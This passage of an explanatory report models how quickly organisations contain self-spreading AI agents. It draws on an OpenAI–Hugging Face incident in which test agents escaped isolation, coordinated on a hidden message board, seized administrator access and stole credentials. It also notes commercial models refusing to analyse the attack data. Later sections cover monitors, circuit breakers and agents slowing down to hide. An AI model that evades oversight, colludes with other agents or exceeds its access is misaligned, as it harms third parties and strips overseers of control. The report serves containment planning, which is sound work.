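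On 5 July, another investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of the service that hosted the board. OpenAI took the service offline the same day and closed the weaknesses it had found. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or see why the messages mattered. Those leaders had not come to see communication between agents as a danger in itself, despite what on-call staff had learned in June.

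*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises the company for missing several chances to spot the activity. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to notice that agents supposed to be isolated were communicating.

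The alert on 19 July came when agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure caused unusual activity in an access system that the company monitored. Agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July without triggering a response, so the size of the board did not cause the alert. The earlier formula, in which detection happens once damage reaches a certain size, suits the outage of 4 July, which heavy traffic from the agents caused. It does not suit the alert on 19 July, which depended on which system the agents happened to touch. For incidents like this, a modeler could give detection a probability per day and raise it when agents move into better-monitored systems.

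Connecting the two incidents took longer still. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Each company had held part of the evidence, and they made the connection four days after the disclosure.

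Once OpenAI understood the July alert, it acted quickly on the test itself and had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. Stopping every related model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the model family behind most of the activity, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. A modeler who ended the action stage on 20 July would miss the shutdown of that version.

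### Hugging Face's containment

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals. The company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

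The incident's response lag also depends on the starting point. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' first action at 02:28 on 9 July and their last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. By that measure, the attempts went on for about four and a half days. OpenAI dates the first successful extraction of data from a Hugging Face worker to 04:38 on 11 July. Starting there gives a lag of about 2.4 days, which is how long the agents had some access to production systems.

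The agents spread through several groups of servers over the weekend of 11–12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should make long lags less common.

Hugging Face's investigators also had far more evidence to read than a human attacker would normally leave. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Language models helped the investigators analyse the log in hours instead of days. But the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data, so they switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident, which would be a form of standby capacity.

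Hugging Face did all this without knowing who was behind the attack. On 16 July it still could not say which model had powered the agents. Containment therefore doesn't require a full explanation, though without one Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. METR found signs that a later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July, and OpenAI's infrastructure remained under attack until 19 July.

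The effect of Hugging Face's action is harder to measure. Board activity had already dropped sharply after the mass exit on 12 July, so anyone fitting a model to message counts could easily credit Hugging Face with a decline that began a day and a half earlier. Forecasters had the same difficulty with Ebola, because people changed their behavior at about the same time as treatment expanded. The evidence that Hugging Face's action mattered is that the remaining agents were still taking data in the early hours of 13 July, and their stolen credentials stopped working later that day.

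### What earlier monitoring might have changed

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that examines the reasoning that agents write down as they work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The alert would have come no later than 04:38 on 10 July, over nine days before the real one. If staff had then taken 5.6 hours to begin stopping runs, as they did on 19 July, they would have begun at least 18 hours before the breach.

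This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company was judging how its own new system would have handled an incident it had already studied. The estimate also covers only the alert, and on 27 June staff received an alert, found the message board and let the run continue.

OpenAI's new rules address that decision more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued despite uncertainty. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. These are targets, so a modeler shouldn't use one hour as the response lag until drills or real incidents show that staff can meet it.

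### How far one case can go

The timing of the spread is better documented than the timing of the response. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, the events of May, or events after 13 July. The dates in the stage table therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's own account, and an error in those dates would directly change the estimate of L.

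The evidence on the spread has gaps too. OpenAI removed some numbers before publication, and METR does not give the size of each batch, so outsiders cannot fit S(t) properly. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and in its tests the typical error was 12 seconds but the worst was about nine hours. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR found mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out deception.

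Until its third visit, METR had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the attack-related activity, and access to more data changed the investigation considerably. An early count during a real incident could be just as incomplete. If damage is doubling, finding only 30% of it makes the outbreak look 1.7 doubling times younger than it is.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. Such an extreme case helps show what can go wrong, but its response lags are not typical.

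The limit on supply is the finding modelers should be most careful about applying to other incidents. It held because OpenAI launched the agents itself, so it would not apply to agents that copied themselves onto other people's machines.

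## Finding which parameters decide the outcome

Nobody can measure every input to a delay model well, so a modeler needs to know which ones are most worth measuring carefully. Sensitivity analysis helps identify them by tracing the uncertainty in a result back to the uncertain inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that many modelers confuse it with uncertainty analysis, which only establishes how uncertain the result is.

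### What a 10% error does

Under exponential growth, damage equals D0 × 2^(L/T), where D0 is the starting damage, L is the lag and T is the doubling time. The lag and the doubling time therefore matter only through their ratio. A lag 10% longer than expected multiplies the damage by 2^(0.1 × L/T), a factor that increases with the lag. Starting damage 10% higher than expected raises the final damage by 10%, whatever the lag. The table assumes a 3-day doubling time.

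| Response lag | Lag 10% longer | Doubling time 10% shorter | Starting damage 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | +7% | +8% | +10% |
| 7 days | +18% | +20% | +10% |
| 14 days | +38% | +43% | +10% |
| 30 days | +100% | +116% | +10% |

For lags under about four days, an error in the starting damage matters most. After that, the other two inputs take over.

*An epidemiological model for the spread of COVID-19* (2020), a South African study, raised and lowered each input by 10% to test its effect. A small change in the transmission rate during the exponential phase had a very large effect on total cases. Two other inputs had no effect on total cases because they only determined whether patients recovered or died. The ranking of inputs therefore depends on which result the modeler looks at. For example, the daily cost of a lost service has no effect on the number of compromised machines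 but may account for most of the total cost.

Changing every input by the same percentage can also mislead, because some inputs are much harder to estimate than others. Investigators might know the doubling time to within 10% but the starting damage only to within a factor of ten. With a 30-day lag, a tenfold error in the starting damage distorts the estimate as much as a true doubling time a quarter shorter than assumed.

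### Three regimes

A ceiling on damage changes which inputs matter. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting damage and damage doubles every 3 days, the response window W is about 30 days.

Moore and colleagues called a worm well contained if it infected under 10% of vulnerable machines, partially contained between 10% and 90%, and uncontained above that. These cutoffs are convenient here, though the researchers admitted they were arbitrary. On the logistic curve, damage passes 10% of the ceiling on day 20 and 90% on day 39. That gap is about 6.3 doubling times, however high the ceiling is.

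The next table gives the final damage as a share of the ceiling for three doubling times.

| Response lag | T = 2 days | T = 3 days | T = 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 97% | 51% | 15% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | almost 100% |

With a 10-day response, damage stays near 1% of the ceiling, and each further day of delay increases the damage by about 26%. Doubling the ceiling would change the damage by less than 1%, so an organisation in this position should study its own response time and how quickly the damage doubles.

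With a 30-day response, a difference of one or two days in the doubling time could decide whether the loss is moderate or almost total, so forecasts are least useful in this case. Castro and colleagues found a similar problem near a different threshold, the one between restrictions that end an epidemic and restrictions that only slow it. When they fitted their model to each Spanish region separately, forecasts varied most for the regions closest to that threshold, and more data did not always narrow the range of forecasts.

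With a 90-day response, the doubling time no longer matters. The ceiling determines the damage, so doubling the ceiling would double the damage. Cutting the lag from 180 days to 90 changes almost nothing, because by day 90 fewer than one vulnerable machine in a million is still untouched.

### Comparing the levers

Suppose an outbreak starts on 10 of 10,000 vulnerable machines and doubles every 3 days. A prepared organisation detects it after 9 days, when it has reached 80 machines. It needs 3 days to recognise the problem, 4 to decide, and 2 to carry out the order and see the growth stop, so its total lag is 18 days. An unprepared organisation is the same, except that it must train staff for 90 days before it can switch the AI system off. Its lag is 104 days.

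| Change | Prepared organisation | Unprepared organisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 600 machines | 10,000 |
| Detection at 20 machines instead of 80 | about 160 | 10,000 |
| Spread half as fast | about 220 | about 9,980 |
| Spread a tenth as fast | about 100 | about 670 |
| Training in 45 days instead of 90 | about 600 | about 9,990 |
| Standby capacity | about 600 (already has it) | about 600 |
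| Ten separate networks of 1,000 machines | about 400 | 1,000 |

Earlier detection helps the prepared organisation a great deal but does not help the unprepared one. Faster training helps the unprepared organisation only a little more, cutting its lag to 59 days, which is still twice the response window. Standby capacity cuts the lag to 18 days, which is within the window.

Slowing the spread also delays detection, so it helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If the doubling time rises to 6 days, detection moves from day 9 to day 18. A modeler who kept detection at day 9 would predict about 80 machines for the prepared organisation instead of 220. Even so, a tenfold reduction in speed, the most that Moore and colleagues expected from limiting new connections, would save the unprepared organisation without any change in its staff.

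Separating networks lowers the ceiling if the outbreak starts in only one of them and the agents can't cross to the others. If one machine in each network were compromised at the start, separation wouldn't lower it. That risk is a reason to separate systems before a crisis. Gruetzemacher includes network segmentation among his circuit breakers, but agents may already be in every segment by the time anyone triggers it.

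The table leaves out cost, and the cheapest lever may be the best one to start with. It also treats the levers as independent, which they may not be. Gruetzemacher expects officials to authorise a shutdown more readily if they know that society can cope with it, so standby capacity might shorten the decision stage too.

### Why changing one input at a time can mislead

The table changes one input at a time, as the South African study did. This is easy to follow because any difference in the result must come from that input, but it can miss the most important facts about a model.

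Suppose the unprepared organisation also needs 90 days to settle who has the authority to order a shutdown, and does this while its staff are training. Having trained staff ready or settling the question of authority in advance would not shorten the 104-day lag on its own, because the response would still have to wait for the other. An analyst who changed one factor at a time would therefore see no effect from either. Doing both cuts the lag to 18 days and the damage from 10,000 machines to about 600.

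Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Faster training is a milder example. It saves about a dozen machines on its own, but about 420 if the agents also spread a tenth as fast. Reaction time and coverage also interacted in Moore and colleagues' worm simulations, where even very fast filters could not make up for gaps in coverage.

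Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much a one-at-a-time analysis leaves out. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Changing one input at a time from the center never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the volume.

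One-at-a-time plots are still useful. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), an article on trust in simulations, notes that varying an input across its whole range shows the shape of its effect, including thresholds. For example, a plot of damage against lag would show the response window.

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. The usual measure is the Sobol index. For an input X, the first-order index is

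S = Var(E[D | X]) / Var(D)

E[D | X] is the average damage when X is fixed and everything else varies. If that average changes a lot as X changes, X explains much of the variance in damage.

The indices for the organisation with two problems can be worked out by hand. Suppose each problem has an even chance of being solved before the crisis, independently of the other. Damage is then 10,000 machines in three of the four equally likely cases and 600 in the fourth. The average damage is 5,300 if the staff are ready and 10,000 if they are not. The variance of these two averages is one third of the total variance, so the index for staff is 1/3. The index for authority is also 1/3, and the remaining third comes from the interaction between the two.

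An input's total index is its first-order index plus all the interactions that involve it. Here it is 2/3 for both inputs, although the one-at-a-time analysis gave both zero. A total index larger than the first-order index is a sign of interactions (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025, *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*).

Sobol indices are calculated for a single output number, so a modeler has to pick one from the damage curve, such as its maximum or its average over time. According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), estimating the index of one input to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. That takes little time with the formulas used here but a great deal with a detailed simulation of a computer network. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend fitting a fast statistical approximation of the slow model, called an emulator, and analysing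 that instead. In their test on a model with ten inputs, an emulator built from 1,000 runs gave the same indices as a standard method with two million.

### Setting up a Monte Carlo run

In a Monte Carlo run, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeler has to supply a range for each input, any correlations between inputs, and one or more growth laws.

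Suppose the prepared organisation is unsure about its lag and the doubling time. It expects a lag of about 18 days, with a 90% chance that the true value is between 9 and 36. For the doubling time it expects about 3 days, with a 90% range from 2 to 4.5. If both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so does their ratio, and the chance of more than n doublings before the response takes effect is

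1 − Φ[ln(n/6)/σ], with σ² = σ_L² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Lσ_T

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 6 is the median of L/T. The spreads σ_L and σ_T are 0.42 and 0.25, and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the lag and the doubling time. This exact formula is also a good check on the simulation code.

On the logistic curve, damage passes 1,000 machines after 6.8 doublings and 9,000 after 13.1.

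| Correlation between lag and doubling time | Chance of more than 1,000 machines | Chance of more than 9,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 40% | 5.4% |
| −0.5 | 42% | 9.0% |

Doubling time and detection delay could plausibly be positively correlated, because slower-spreading agents take longer to detect. They could also be negatively correlated, if the most capable agents both spread faster and hide better. The correlation hardly affects the chance of a moderate loss, but it changes the chance of an almost total loss more than fivefold, so a modeler who assumes independence for convenience may badly misjudge the worst cases. Correlated inputs also rule out ordinary Sobol indices. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest using Shapley values, a method from game theory that can divide the output variance among dependent inputs.

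With no correlation, the median damage is about 600 machines and the mean about 2,000. More than 70% of the runs end below the mean, so the mean alone describes neither the usual outcome nor the bad ones. The chance of exceeding a limit that matters to the organisation is more useful. A planner could also report the 95th percentile (about 9,100 machines here), as Moore and colleagues did for worms.

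The growth law is also uncertain. Suppose the modeler gives a 60% weight to logistic growth and 25% to the generalized growth law with p = 0.5, under which the chance of passing 1,000 machines is about 0.1%. The remaining 15% goes to a law like that of Crawley and Tanaka, with a critical population well above ten, so the outbreak dies out. The overall chance of passing 1,000 machines is then about 24%. It would be better to report the chance under each law too, which is 40% for logistic growth and almost zero for the other two. The weights are opinions, and readers who disagree with them can then substitute their own.

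Uncertainty also affects how fast a response to aim for. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) found that averaging over plausible parameter values lowered the expected effect of an intervention, yet the best policy used more vaccination and contact reduction. The running example shows how both can be true.

If the doubling time is known to be 3 days, shortening a 30-day response by a day saves about 580 machines. If it is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 days, the average saving is only about 300, because in some cases the damage is already near its ceiling and in others it is still small. For a 20-day response, a day saves about 190 machines if the doubling time is known and about 370 if it is uncertain. Suppose shortening the response by a day is worthwhile only if it saves at least 250 machines. An organisation with a 30-day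 response should then shorten it to about 21 days if it knows the doubling time, and to about 17 if it doesn't.

### How these models mislead

Some errors push the predicted damage in a known direction, so a reader can partly correct for them.

| Error | Predicted damage is | Size in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fitted curve past its data | Usually too high | The 2014 Ebola forecast was about 22 times the reported cases |
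| Leaving recognition out of the lag | Too low | Omitting 3 days gives 310 machines instead of 600 |
| Ignoring damage to the responders' tools | Too low | 600 machines instead of 3,400 |
| Assuming that the AI keeps its pace | Too low or too high | Depends on how the AI reacts |

A curve extrapolated beyond its data is usually too high because most growth slows down. It will be too low if agents improve during the crisis, or if the modeler mistakes a temporary slowdown for a plateau. A good fit to past data gives little assurance that the forecast will be accurate. Castro and colleagues' model matched Spain's cases well up to the peak, but within about two weeks the real numbers had moved away from its most likely forecast.

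Recognition time is easy to leave out because incident logs often begin with the alert that finally led to action. Measuring OpenAI's response time from the alert of 19 July, for example, omits the weeks of earlier warnings.

Damage to tools makes the lag depend on the damage. Responders may lose their email, their monitoring or the accounts they need to shut machines down. If every doubling adds d days of work to a planned lag L0, then L = L0 + d × L/T, which gives

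L = L0 / (1 − d/T)

If damage doubles every 3 days and each doubling adds one day to an 18-day plan, the lag becomes 27 days and the damage reaches about 3,400 machines. If each doubling adds three days or more, the response never finishes. Gruetzemacher's rule for circuit breakers addresses this problem by requiring the system to disconnect by default if the breaker fails or someone tampers with it.

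An AI system that reacts to the response can make the damage estimate too high or too low. Gruetzemacher describes an adversarial system as one that adapts and works against containment, and suggests that a system expecting to be replaced might take large risks. That could shorten the doubling time just as responders begin to act. He also thinks that strong, credible containment measures might deter such a system. Slower spread can still increase the damage if it delays detection. If agents spread half as fast in order to hide, and the prepared organisation notices them at 640 machines instead of 80, the damage rises from about 600 machines to about 1,600.

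Modelers can also make results look more certain than they are. Saltelli and colleagues warn that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range, which tempts people to narrow the input ranges until the output looks acceptable. Doing so may hide the worst cases even if the middle estimate stays the same.

### Are the models too speculative to guide policy?

Nobody has observed a self-spreading population of AI agents in the wild, so most of the inputs are guesses, and the output can change a thousandfold within the range of those guesses. Officials may also trust a precise number more than they should. Saltelli and colleagues cite the historian Naomi Oreskes's argument that we learn less from a failed model prediction than from a failed prediction based on a physical law, because the fault could lie in the model's data, equations or code. They add that different teams can build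 quite different models from the same data.

Epidemic modelers have already faced much of this problem. CovidSim, a simulation that influenced British policy in 2020, turned out to be very sensitive to its inputs. In *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a report from CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, the researchers who tested CovidSim say this sensitivity is "not a reason to disregard modelling". They want forecasts to combine many simulations with slightly different assumptions and give a range of probabilities. Castro and colleagues are much more pessimistic about forecasting, but they also accept forecasts that give probabilities of different outcomes.

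That reply works less well for AI, because epidemiologists could estimate their ranges from real outbreaks. A better defense is that a model can rank measures without predicting when anything will happen. For example, two of the levers above are detecting the outbreak at a quarter of the size and splitting 10,000 machines into ten networks. Detection leaves less damage if the original lag is shorter than about 8.4 doubling times; beyond that, separation does. To use this result, a planner needs to know only whether the response is likely to take more or fewer than eight or nine doublings, not the doubling time or the date of the crisis. For an organisation that would need months to act, separation leaves less damage under almost any doubling time that would worry it.

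*Dynamical models of AI governability*, a post from the AI research group EleutherAI, takes this approach to a related problem. It models the AI labor that builds future AI as a contest between work that supports human oversight and work that undermines it. Under its central assumptions, the share of uncooperative work settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the researchers treat as high risk. They use the model to find the uncertainties that would reverse this outcome, and they caution against reading it as a forecast of one likely future. The share would fall just below 10% if cooperative systems accidentally produced uncooperative ones half as often as assumed, if uncooperative systems were about 30% less effective at propagating themselves, or if detection and repair were three to six times more effective.

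Those findings give researchers something to measure. The post's further conclusion that the world invests far too little in safety is less certain, because it depends on the central estimate and on a 10% threshold that the researchers themselves call somewhat arbitrary.

A ranking can also be wrong because it rests on a false assumption. Separate networks rank high because the model assumes that agents can't cross between them. If one stolen password opens all ten networks, separating them doesn't limit the damage, and random sampling within the model won't reveal the problem. Before acting on a ranking, a planner should therefore have someone try to break the assumption behind the top-ranked measure, in this case by hiring a security team to try to cross between the networks.
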